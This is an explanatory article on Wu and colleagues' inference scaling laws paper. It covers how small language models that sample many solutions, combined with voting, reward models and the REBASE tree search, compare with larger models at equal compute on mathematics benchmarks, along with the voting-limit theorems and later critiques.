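# Wu et al.'s "Inference Scaling Laws": when a smaller language model with more sampling or search beats a larger one

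## The question the paper asked and the terms it uses

With a fixed amount of computation per question, a small language model that generates many solutions to a mathematics problem and then selects one answer is often more accurate than a model several times its size that can generate only a few. Once the budget is large enough that more solutions stop helping the small model, the larger model does better.

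In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) reached this result by giving inference, the running of a trained model, its own compute budget. Scaling laws are empirical formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data and computation, and until then they had mostly dealt with training. Yangzhen Wu, of Tsinghua University, did the work while visiting Carnegie Mellon University, where Zhiqing Sun, Shanda Li, Sean Welleck and Yiming Yang were based.

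Wu and colleagues posted a first version on the preprint server arXiv on 1 August 2024, under the title *An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Inference for Problem-Solving with Language Models*, and revised it that October and again in March 2025. A version appeared at MATH-AI, a workshop of the NeurIPS 2024 conference, and the final paper was a poster at ICLR in April 2025. The main claim is broader in the ICLR abstract than in the workshop abstract. In the workshop abstract, they wrote that Llemma-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), beat the 34-billion-parameter Llemma-34B at every budget when the small model used their tree search and the large one used plain majority voting. In the ICLR abstract, they wrote that the small model wins "across all tested inference strategies". The body of the ICLR paper keeps the narrower comparison,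 which is safer to rely on.

### Budgets for training, budgets for answering

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls along smooth power laws as the model, its training data and its training computation grow. A developer with a fixed budget then has to decide how much of it should go into a bigger model and how much into more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out. They looked for the model size $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ that minimise the loss $L$ for a given amount of computation $C$:

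$$N_{\text{opt}}(C),\, D_{\text{opt}}(C) = \underset{N,D\ \text{s.t.}\ \text{FLOPs}(N,D)=C}{\arg\min}\ L(N,D)$$

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so that a model twice as large gets twice the data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of compute as an earlier model called Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

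The Chinchilla rule ignores the computation needed to run a model after it is trained. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) fixed the quality a developer wants and minimised the sum of training and serving computation, $6ND_{\text{tr}} + 2ND_{\text{inf}}$, where $D_{\text{tr}}$ is the number of training tokens and $D_{\text{inf}}$ the number of tokens the model will process for users over its lifetime. A developer who plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion tokens of demand would use 17 per cent less computation in total by instead training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data until it is equally good. But the formula assumes that each request gets one pass through the model, so it leaves out the option of using more computation on a request to get a better answer.

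Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a neural network with a tree search, to play the connection game Hex. Jones varied the size of the search at playing time between 1 and 512 nodes. On a 9×9 board, a player trained with ten times more computation needed about fifteen times less search to reach the same strength, down to a floor of one node. Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less computation at playing time than in training. To explain the near-even exchange, Jones suggested that a search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in every position the program might meet.

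### The problem and its unit of cost

Wu and colleagues took the form of the Chinchilla problem and moved it to the other side of training:

$$(N_{\text{opt}}(C),\, T_{\text{opt}}(C);\, \mathcal{S}) = \underset{(N,T,\mathcal{S})\ \text{s.t.}\ \text{FLOPs}(N,T,\mathcal{S})=C}{\arg\min}\ E(N,T;\mathcal{S})$$

Here $E$ is the error rate, the share of test problems for which the submitted answer is wrong. $N$ is the number of model parameters, and $T$ is the number of tokens the model generates for a question across all its attempts. $\mathcal{S}$ is the inference strategy, the procedure that produces the attempts and turns them into one answer. $C$ is the computation allowed per question. Wu et al. use the term compute-optimal inference for a combination of $N$, $T$ and $\mathcal{S}$ that solves this optimization problem.

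The resemblance to Chinchilla is partly a matter of notation. Hoffmann and colleagues could train models of any size and fit a smooth curve through the losses. Wu and colleagues had only a short list of strategies and models that were already trained, so they had to run the combinations to find which gave the lowest error at each budget. $C$ excludes the compute used to train the models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, later included it, choosing model size, training tokens and number of samples together, with one budget for training and one for inference. Under their formulas, the optimal models are much smaller than Chinchilla's rule would give and are trained for much longer.

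Wu and colleagues describe themselves as the first to formulate the inference problem, though *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) had just compared a small and a large Llama 3 model at equal inference computation. Charlie Snell and colleagues were working on a closely related question at the same time.

The unit of cost is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. For each token a model generates, the count is roughly $2N$, a rule that comes from Kaplan and colleagues. The factor of two is there because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the token passes through the network. A 7-billion-parameter model that writes a 280-token solution therefore spends

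$$2 \times 7\times10^{9} \times 280 \approx 3.9\times10^{12}$$

or about 3.9 trillion FLOPs. That is also the figure Wu and colleagues report for one Llemma-7B solution on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for high-school students. For Llemma-34B they report 19 trillion. One solution from the large model costs as much as nearly five from the small one, so at the low end of the budget the choice is between one good attempt and five weaker ones.

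The rule leaves something out. To write a new token, a model also looks back over the earlier ones (the operation called attention), and this work grows with the length of the text. In the fuller formula that Kaplan and colleagues give, a forward pass costs

$$2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{model}}$$

where $n_{\text{layer}}$ is the number of layers, $n_{\text{ctx}}$ the number of tokens in view and $d_{\text{model}}$ the width of the network. For a standard design the second term is $n_{\text{ctx}}/(12\,d_{\text{model}})$ times the first. Wu and colleagues capped solutions at 1,024 tokens, and a typical 7-billion-parameter model is 4,096 wide, so the omission comes to about 2 per cent. Brown and colleagues give the attention term twice that weight and count the prompt once for all samples, which changes little for short solutions.

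A larger omission is the compute used by the second model that some strategies need to score solutions. Wu and colleagues count only the FLOPs of the model that generates solutions, so they report 125.4 trillion FLOPs for 32 Llemma-7B samples on MATH whether or not a scoring model is used.

### Five answers to one problem

The model that writes the solutions is the policy model, and the model that scores them is the reward model. Ideally, correct solutions get higher scores. A process reward model scores a solution step by step, so it can also score an unfinished one. Wu and colleagues used a process reward model throughout.

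The simplest strategy needs no scores. In greedy decoding the policy model takes the most probable token at every step, which yields a single solution. Every other strategy in the paper needs variety, so the policy model draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, and repeated runs give different solutions. Suppose the question is how many rolls are left when a baker makes 4 trays of 12 and sells 19. The answer is 48 − 19 = 29. A common slip is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which gives 31. Five invented samples might look like this:

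| Sample | Final answer | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 29 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 31 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 29 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 31 | 0.1 |

**Majority voting** returns the most frequent final answer, here 31, by three votes to two. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a replacement for greedy decoding, on the idea that different lines of reasoning should agree on a correct answer more often than on any particular wrong one. Despite the name, the winner needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half. The method fails when the model tends to give a particular wrong answer more often than the correct one. More samples do not fix this, as Wu et al.'s theorems on voting make precise.

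**Best-of-n** returns the answer from the highest-scoring solution. That is sample 1, so the result is 31 again, this time because the reward model scored one wrong solution too highly.

**Weighted voting** adds up the scores of the samples that gave each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. The two correct samples total 1.5 and the three wrong ones 1.2, so this rule returns 29. If the reward model had given sample 4 a score of 0.3, the totals would have been 1.1 and 1.2, and all three rules would have returned the wrong answer even though two samples were correct.

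Brown and colleagues use the term coverage for the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, whether or not a selection rule picks it. Researchers also call this pass@k, where $k$ is the number of samples. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.4$, five attempts give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. To estimate pass@k from real data, Brown and colleagues draw a larger pool of samples and calculate how often a random subset of $k$ would include a correct one. With the five samples above and $k=2$, three of the ten possible pairs contain only wrong answers, so the estimate is 0.7.

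When a machine can check answers, as unit tests do for code and proof checkers do for formal mathematics, coverage equals the share of problems solved. For word problems with no checker, coverage is only an upper limit on that share, because the system still has to pick out a correct sample. Wu et al. define the error $E$ on the answer the system submits, so a strategy gets no credit for a correct solution it fails to select.

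### Searching before the answer is finished

Voting and best-of-n spend as much on a solution that went wrong in its first line as on a promising one. A tree search tries to avoid this by treating partial solutions as nodes, each of which can continue in several ways. The best-known version is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Wu and colleagues included because of its record in board games. It repeats a cycle:

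1. Starting from the question, go down the tree by choosing at each node the child $s$ with the highest value of
$$Q(s) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(\text{parent})}{n(s)}}$$
where $Q(s)$ is the average quality found so far below that child, $n$ counts visits and $c$ sets how much the search explores.
2. On reaching a node that has no children yet, generate several next steps and have a value model score them.
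3. Pass the new scores back up the path, updating the visit counts and averages.

The square root term keeps the search from settling on one branch too early. Take a node with ten visits and $c=1$, the setting Wu and colleagues used. A child with quality 0.7 and eight visits scores about 1.24, and a child with quality 0.5 and two visits scores about 1.57, so the search picks the second child, which has lower quality but fewer visits. Many branches only guide the search and never become finished solutions that could vote, and Wu and colleagues say the method often uses dozens of times as many tokens as simpler ones. They designed their own tree search, REBASE, to still judge partial solutions early while using close to the same amount of compute as ordinary sampling.

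In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the ways of spending extra computation on an answer, including all of these, into lengthening a single line of reasoning, sampling finished solutions and choosing among them, and searching over unfinished ones. If a single line of reasoning starts from a misconception, the model can recover only by correcting itself. When a model samples finished solutions, their usefulness depends on the rule for choosing among them. A search that prunes every path to the correct answer cannot recover it, however much more computation it uses. Many systems are hybrids, including MCTS and REBASE in Wu and colleagues' experiments, which search first and then choose an answer by vote or best-of-n.

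Wu and colleagues studied sampling and search. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length, instead rely on a single long chain of reasoning. In the formal problem this is another way to raise $T$, but Wu and colleagues did not test it, and the $2N$ estimate of compute per token becomes less accurate for such long outputs. Hariri and colleagues let their models write up to 81,920 tokens per answer, and one model, at its highest effort setting, hit that limit in 16 per cent of its attempts at competition problems. By the fuller formula of Kaplan and colleagues, a 4,096-wide model with ordinary attention would by that point use about 2.7 times as much compute on each token as $2N$ predicts.

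## Theory: the limit of voting and the design of REBASE

Wu and colleagues proved that, with unlimited samples, majority voting returns the final answer the model is most likely to give. They also proved a corresponding result for weighted voting. These results imply a limit on accuracy, which they designed REBASE to raise by changing which solutions are voted on, although their proofs do not cover REBASE.

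### Where voting settles

A model can reach the same answer through many lines of reasoning. Let $\pi(r,y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model, given problem $x$, writes reasoning $r$ and then answer $y$. The total probability of an answer is the sum over all the reasoning that leads to it:

$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{r}\pi(r,y\mid x)$$

Theorem 1 covers a set of $m$ problems $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$. As the number of samples $n$ grows, the accuracy of majority voting converges, with probability one, to

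$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}\Big[\,y_i=\arg\max_{y}\tilde\pi(y\mid x_i)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In words, accuracy converges to the share of problems whose correct answer has the largest total probability. The gap between expected accuracy and this limit shrinks at least as fast as $c^{-n}$, up to a constant factor, for some $c>1$.

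The proof starts with a single problem. Let $d$ be the difference in probability between the top answer and the runner-up. Each new sample raises the top answer's lead in votes by one, lowers it by one or leaves it alone, and on average it adds $d$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its mean, then gives

$$P(\text{runner-up level or ahead after } n \text{ samples})\le e^{-nd^2/2}$$

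Every other answer is at least as far behind, so the same bound holds for each. Adding the bounds over the set $A$ of possible answers shows that the vote misses the top answer with probability at most $|A|\,e^{-nd^2/2}$. The sum of these probabilities over all $n$ is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the top answer stays ahead from some point on. For a whole set of problems, the one where the top answer has the smallest lead determines $c$.

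The argument requires a single most likely answer, because a vote between two equally likely answers does not converge. Wu and colleagues leave this assumption implicit. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives nearly the same bound, with $|A|-1$ in place of $|A|$, and states the uniqueness assumption explicitly.

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, gives the right answer 35 per cent of the time, and spreads the other 20 per cent over other wrong answers. Then $d=0.10$, and the probability that the right answer catches up is at most $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$ after 100 samples and $e^{-5}\approx0.007$ after 1,000. A normal approximation puts the actual probabilities lower, at roughly 0.14 and 0.0002. A vote over 1,000 samples is therefore almost never right, even though a single sample is right 35 per cent of the time.

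Accuracy can fall towards its limit as well as rise. Wu and colleagues' proof bounds only the size of the difference between expected accuracy and its limit, although their theorem writes expected accuracy as the limit minus a shrinking term, which suggests an approach from below. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports measurements in which voting over 64 samples gave small models lower expected accuracy than a single sample on most of the problems in a hard science benchmark.

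The theorem shows that voting saturates exponentially, but gives little idea of how many samples this takes. The full bound grows with the size of $A$, which contains every string up to a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, answers of up to ten tokens and $d=0.10$, the bound stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until about 21,000 samples. Grouping the rare answers together mostly fixes this. In the example they total 20 per cent, so even combined they trail the top answer by 25 points and soon stop mattering. The problem is harder when the top two answers are close. If they are 2 points apart, the bound for that pair is still 0.14 after 10,000 samples.

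### What a reward model has to get right

Theorem 2 replaces the probability of an answer with its reward-weighted probability:

$$\sum_{r}\pi(r,y\mid x)\,\rho(x,r,y)$$

where $\rho$ is the reward model's score for the solution. This equals the answer's probability multiplied by the average score of the solutions that reach it. The proof is the same with the new quantity substituted, though Hoeffding's inequality also needs the scores to stay within a fixed range, a condition the theorem leaves out.

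In the example above, suppose solutions with the right answer score 0.8 on average and solutions with the common wrong answer score 0.5. Weighting the votes by score gives the right answer a total of $0.35\times0.8=0.28$ and the common wrong answer $0.45\times0.5=0.225$. With enough samples, weighted voting therefore chooses the right answer, provided none of the scattered mistakes has a higher total, while plain voting would choose the common wrong answer.

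Wu and colleagues remark informally that weighted voting has the higher limit whenever the reward model is "better than random", meaning that it gives correct solutions higher rewards on average. That condition is too weak. Take a problem that plain voting solves:

| Answer | Probability | Average score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Tempting mistake | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
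| Scattered mistakes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |

This reward model is better than random, since correct solutions score 0.6 on average and incorrect ones about 0.51. Weighted voting still selects the tempting mistake, because the low scores that pull down the average for incorrect solutions belong to scattered errors that would have lost the vote anyway.

To win a weighted vote, the right answer must beat each wrong answer separately. The right answer's average score divided by the wrong answer's must exceed the wrong answer's probability divided by the right answer's. Here the score ratio is 0.75 and the probability ratio is 0.875, so the right answer loses. If the right answer's average score is at least as high as each wrong answer's on every problem, weighted voting solves every problem that plain voting solves. To do strictly better, it must also solve at least one problem that plain voting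 gets wrong.

Tempting mistakes of this kind are common. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems, and a third of these answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. Wu and colleagues report that weighted voting consistently beat plain voting, but plain voting did slightly better in two of their MATH comparisons, both on solutions from REBASE.

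### Coverage keeps rising

Coverage does not have this limit. A correct answer that appears once in 1,000 samples will probably turn up in 10,000, even though it will never win the vote. As the number of samples grows, coverage approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving.

The gap between coverage and voting accuracy can be very large. Iyengar reanalysed the samples that Brown and colleagues had released, which include 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each of 128 MATH problems. Coverage reached 98 per cent, while majority voting stayed near 43 per cent. Brown and colleagues had reported a similar pattern. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent, while the largest gain from any of their voting or reward-model rules was from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent. If the vote has settled near 43 per cent, Theorem 1 implies that on roughly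 70 of the 128 problems the model can produce the right answer but produces one particular wrong answer more often.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the limit on voting the modal ceiling, after the mode, or most common answer. They say the vote settles after a few dozen samples, far fewer than the bound in the proof would suggest.

Part of the 98 per cent is probably luck, because coverage on MATH depends only on the final answer, and many of the answers are short numbers. Brown and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters. It was right 0.27 per cent of the time with one sample and had 57 per cent coverage with 10,000. So weak a model probably can't really solve more than half of these problems. A perfect answer checker would still give credit for the lucky answers, but a checker that also evaluated the reasoning would reject some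 of them.

Coverage also rises more slowly than an average success rate suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27 per cent of the time on average, which would give 96 per cent coverage after ten attempts if all problems were equally hard. Iyengar calculated only 61 per cent from the success rates on individual problems. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

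### How REBASE spends its budget

Within this theory there are two ways to raise the ceiling: score finished solutions better, or change the distribution that the solutions come from. REBASE does the second by having the process reward model intervene while the solutions are still being written. It works as follows:

1. The policy model writes $N$ separate first steps for the question, and the budget starts at $B_0=N$.
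2. The reward model scores every partial solution at the current depth $i$.
3. The algorithm counts the solutions that have just finished, $C_i$, and subtracts them from the budget: $B_i=B_{i-1}-C_i$. When the budget reaches zero, the search stops and the finished solutions go to a vote or to best-of-n.
4. Otherwise it divides the budget among the unfinished solutions. Solution $j$, with score $R_j$, gets
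$$W_j=\text{Round}\left(B_i\,\frac{e^{R_j/T_b}}{\sum_k e^{R_k/T_b}}\right)$$
continuations, where $T_b$ is a setting called the balance temperature.
5. The policy model writes that many next steps for each solution, and the procedure returns to step 2.

The fraction in step 4 is a softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. A low temperature concentrates the shares on the best scores, and a high one evens them out. Wu and colleagues set it to 0.1, so an advantage of 0.1 in score multiplies a solution's share by $e$, about 2.7. With four partial solutions and a budget of 4, a round might go like this:

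| Score | Weight relative to the best | Share of the budget | Share × 4 | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 70.4% | 2.82 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.368 | 25.9% | 1.04 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.050 | 3.5% | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0 |

The two weakest attempts end here, and four new partial solutions go into the next round. If one of them is complete, the budget drops to 3, and REBASE divides it among the other three according to their reward scores.

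The rounded counts do not always add up to the budget. *ETS* (Hooper, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.2 as the default temperature in the published REBASE code. At that temperature, the same four scores yield 2, 1, 0 and 0 continuations, one short of the budget.

Rounding also cuts off partial solutions with low weights, and a bigger budget does not prevent this. Each depth has about as many partial solutions as continuations to allocate, so a solution's share depends on how its weight compares with the average. A solution with less than half the average weight gets no continuations, whether $N$ is 4 or 4,000. At a temperature of 0.1, a drop of only 0.07 in score halves the weight. So if the reward model scores every version of the correct first step too low, raising $N$ will not bring that step back.

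MCTS traditionally estimates the value of a position by running rollouts, which are trial continuations. REBASE instead uses the reward model's score. The MCTS that Wu and colleagues ran for comparison also took its values from the reward model, so REBASE's compute saving over that version comes more from how it searches. MCTS leaves many branches unfinished, while REBASE extends all its surviving branches together until they are complete and their answers can be counted in the vote.

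Theorems 1 and 2 assume independent samples from a fixed distribution, and REBASE breaks that assumption. Its solutions can share early steps, and the number of descendants each step has depends on the scores of competing steps. On MATH, Wu and colleagues saw REBASE level off at a higher accuracy than sampling. They hypothesize that it behaves like sampling from a model that assigns higher probability to correct answers, in which case the theorems would imply a higher accuracy limit. They leave the formal analysis of tree search to future work.

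*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides some theory for a simpler method than REBASE. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step. Suppose the right next token has probability $1/C$ at each of $L$ steps. The whole correct sequence then has probability $C^{-L}$, so sampling complete solutions takes on the order of $C^L$ attempts. The paper proves that a beam search that filters out rare tokens can avoid this exponential growth with length, provided that the model assigns the correct path a higher probability than any rival path at every depth. The guarantee does not carry over to REBASE, which ranks partial solutions with a separate reward model instead of the model's own probabilities.

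### Paying for the same idea twice

The main theoretical criticism of REBASE is that it treats every partial solution as a separate bet. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Every Rollout Counts*, asked how to divide $N$ continuations among $k$ candidates so that at least one succeeds. (They call each parallel attempt a rollout, which is a different use of the word from the one in MCTS.) If candidate $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ per attempt, independently of the others, and receives $B_i$ attempts, the chance of at least one success is

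$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)^{B_i}$$

The true $p_i$ are unknown, so Wang and colleagues model each as a random variable whose mean is the normalised reward score $w_i$, with a parameter $\kappa$ for how far to trust that score. With complete trust, the whole budget should go to the top candidate. For intermediate trust, they derive the approximate rule $B_i\approx(N+k\kappa)w_i-\kappa$, under which a candidate's budget rises linearly with its score. They conclude that REBASE is close to optimal if the candidates are independent.

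That reading is generous, because the approximation holds when each candidate gets many continuations or the scores are highly reliable, but REBASE gives out about one continuation per candidate. When trust in the scores is very low and there are as many candidates as continuations, their own result implies that each candidate should get one, which is ordinary sampling.

Candidates often repeat one another in different words, and REBASE gives each copy its own share of the budget. Suppose two near-identical partial solutions each score 0.80 and a rival with a different approach scores 0.85. At a temperature of 0.1, the rival's weight is 1.65 times that of either duplicate. REBASE gives the duplicates 55 per cent of the budget between them and the rival 45 per cent, even though the rival scores higher. If each idea counted once, the rival would get 62 per cent. In general, an idea with score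 $R_j$ that appears $k_j$ times gets a share proportional to $k_j e^{R_j/T_b}$. Wang and colleagues argue that the share should be proportional to $e^{R_j/T_b}$ alone.

Whether the extra weight is a mistake depends on the goal. A second copy of an idea adds little if the goal is to find at least one correct solution, but majority voting relies on repetition as evidence that an answer is right. The proof that REBASE's division is suboptimal measures its distance from equal treatment of ideas, so it cannot settle whether ideas should be treated equally.

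Their alternative, DORA (Direction-Oriented Resource Allocation), uses an embedding model to turn each partial solution into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. It then gives less weight to solutions that closely resemble others, so two exact copies would each count about half as much.

Wang and colleagues tested both methods on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct writing the solutions and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scoring them:

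| Method | Rollouts | Accuracy | Total FLOPs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBASE | 256 | 67.4% | $3.11\times10^{15}$ | 490 s |
| DORA | 64 | 68.7% | $8.92\times10^{14}$ | 124 s |

DORA was slightly more accurate than REBASE with about 3.5 times less computation. These totals include the reward model, which accounts for 87 per cent of REBASE's FLOPs, and the embedding model, about a quarter of DORA's. The ratio overstates DORA's advantage if REBASE's accuracy levelled off well before 256 rollouts, since the last rollouts would then have added computation but little accuracy. DORA was also more accurate at equal numbers of rollouts. Its lead grew with the budget and was largest on the harder problems, which fits the idea that duplicates accumulate as a search gets wider.

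Other researchers have kept REBASE's formula but made the search tree smaller. ETS removes redundant branches and then applies the REBASE weights to the rest. With Llemma-34B and a search width of 256, Hooper and colleagues found that ETS shrank the KV cache (the stored record of earlier tokens that a model uses to generate each new one) by a factor of 1.8 and raised throughput by a factor of 1.4, at similar accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cuts the budget wherever the candidate next steps are nearly the same. Adding this method to REBASE on MATH500 lowered token use from 12,400 to 11,700 per problem. Accuracy rose from 58.3 to 61.0 per cent, but that difference was within the spread of the runs.

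## The authors' experiments on model size and search

Wu and colleagues tested these ideas on school mathematics, where a program can check final answers. They ran five models from Pythia, a family of general-purpose language models, on the grade-school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark to see how the best model size changes with the budget. These models range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. To compare strategies, they ran Llemma-7B and Llemma-34B on GSM8K and MATH500, and added the general-purpose Mistral-7B to see whether the results held outside the Llemma family.

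Wu et al. first fine-tuned the models on MetaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with worked solutions, which they reformatted into separate steps. For the Pythia models, they used only the GSM8K part. They did all the scoring with a single reward model, a Llemma-34B they had fine-tuned on Math-Shepherd, a synthetic dataset for training process reward models. This reward model was nearly five times the size of the smaller Llemma model whose solutions it scored.

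The models and tests are now dated. Llemma, Mistral-7B and Pythia all date from 2023, and the highest MATH500 accuracy in the main results is 49.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues later got 68.7 per cent by pairing a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters with a better reward model. The comparisons between configurations are still informative, but the absolute scores don't show what small models can do now.

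### Five Pythia models on one budget

For every Pythia model, the error rate fell as the number of sampled solutions rose, then flattened. With little compute, the small models had the lowest error because they could generate many solutions with the compute a large model needed for one or two. Once the small models' error rates flattened, the larger models achieved lower error.

Wu and colleagues fitted a line through the best model size $N$ at each budget $C$:

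$$\log_{10}(C) = 1.19\,\log_{10}(N) + 2.03$$

Solving for $N$, and using the rule that $C = 2NT$ for $T$ generated tokens, gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{1/1.19} \approx C^{0.84}, \qquad T_{\text{opt}} = \frac{C}{2N_{\text{opt}}} \propto C^{0.16}$$

With ten times the compute budget, the optimal model is therefore about 6.9 times as large and generates only about 1.4 times as many tokens. The table applies the equation to the three budgets that Wu et al. marked in their plot. The last column assumes about 165 tokens per solution, the length implied by Llemma-7B's reported compute on GSM8K.

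| Budget (trillion FLOPs) | Best model size | Tokens | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.46 billion | 2,400 | 14 |
| 17.6 | 2.7 billion | 3,300 | 20 |
| 141 | 15 billion | 4,600 | 28 |

The budget grows 64-fold from top to bottom, while the model grows 33-fold and the number of solutions only doubles. So a smaller model is better when the larger one is too big for the budget, but not in general. Someone with more compute should put most of it into a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found a more even split for training, where ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the data.

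The exponents are somewhat uncertain because they come from five model sizes in one family on one benchmark, and the 15 billion in the last row is larger than any Pythia model tested. The equation also transfers badly to Llemma models on MATH500. Wu and colleagues found that Llemma-7B stayed ahead of Llemma-34B until the smaller model had sampled 128 solutions, which is about 500 trillion FLOPs. For that budget, the Pythia equation gives an optimal size of 44 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues think accuracy levels off later on MATH than on GSM8K because a model spreads its probability over more answers on harder problems, so a vote needs more samples to settle. This would account for some of the mismatch.

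### Seven billion parameters against 34 billion

The most direct comparison of sizes is in a table that Wu and colleagues have included since the paper's first version. It compares 32 solutions from Llemma-7B with 8 from Llemma-34B. The smaller model used 16 to 18 per cent less compute to generate its solutions, so the budgets are close but slightly favour the larger model.

| Test | Strategy | 7B, 32 solutions | 34B, 8 solutions |
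|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Majority voting | 41.0% | 39.9% |
| MATH500 | Weighted voting | 43.5% | 41.0% |
| MATH500 | REBASE, weighted voting | 46.8% | 42.9% |
| GSM8K | Majority voting | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| GSM8K | Weighted voting | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| GSM8K | REBASE, weighted voting | 87.3% | 86.9% |

The small model beats the large one in every comparison on MATH500. On GSM8K, it does clearly worse with plain voting, slightly worse with weighted voting and slightly better with REBASE. A likely reason is that it starts further behind on GSM8K. With greedy decoding, Llemma-7B trailed Llemma-34B by 10 points on GSM8K (68.5 against 78.4 per cent) but by only 3 on MATH500 (30.0 against 33.0). Extra samples also stop helping sooner on GSM8K.

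Some of these gaps are too small to be strong evidence. A difference of 1.1 points on MATH500 is five or six problems. Wu and colleagues averaged several runs, which reduces the noise from random sampling but not from the choice of the 500 test problems. For two models near 45 per cent, that choice alone gives the gap a standard error of roughly two to three points. The 3.9-point lead with REBASE is stronger evidence than the 1.1-point lead with majority voting, though neither is overwhelming.

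These results support the ICLR abstract's broad claim for Llemma-7B only if the reader adds "at a similar budget". The highest accuracy in the main results, 49.2 per cent, belongs to Llemma-34B, using REBASE with 32 solutions and 4.8 times the generation compute that Llemma-7B used to reach 46.8 per cent. Llemma-7B did match Llemma-34B when the larger model went without tree search. Llemma-34B then needed a weighted vote over 64 ordinary samples, and about eight times the smaller model's generation compute, to reach 46.7 per cent. Wu and colleagues are more modest in the body of the paper, where they estimate that Llemma-7B needs about half the FLOPs of Llemma-34B for comparable accuracy when both use the same strategy.

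### REBASE against sampling and MCTS

REBASE beat ordinary sampling with several times less computation. All the MATH500 figures below use weighted voting, and the FLOPs cover generation only.

| Model | Strategy | Solutions | Trillion FLOPs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Sampling | 32 | 109 | 39.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Sampling | 256 | 870 | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | REBASE | 32 | 136 | 45.0% |
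| Llemma-7B | Sampling | 32 | 125 | 43.5% |
| Llemma-7B | Sampling | 256 | 1,000 | 45.5% |
| Llemma-7B | REBASE | 32 | 148 | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B | Sampling | 64 | 1,210 | 46.7% |
| Llemma-34B | REBASE | 32 | 708 | 49.2% |

For Llemma-7B, REBASE with 32 solutions was more accurate than sampling with 256, at about a seventh of the compute. That ratio depends heavily on the choice of 256 samples, because going from 32 to 256 multiplied the compute by eight but added only 2 points. Almost any improvement in accuracy would therefore look like a huge saving in compute next to the 256-sample run. Comparing equal numbers of solutions is fairer, and the gains are still good, though less dramatic. REBASE gained 3.3 points for 18 per cent more FLOPs with Llemma-7B, and 5.3 points for 25 per cent more with Mistral-7B.

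Much of the gain comes from using the reward model earlier. With Llemma-7B, switching from plain to weighted voting added 2.5 points to sampling but only 0.7 to REBASE. Wu and colleagues suggest that REBASE has already filtered out the low-scoring solutions before the vote, so the remaining scores are too similar for weighting to change many results.

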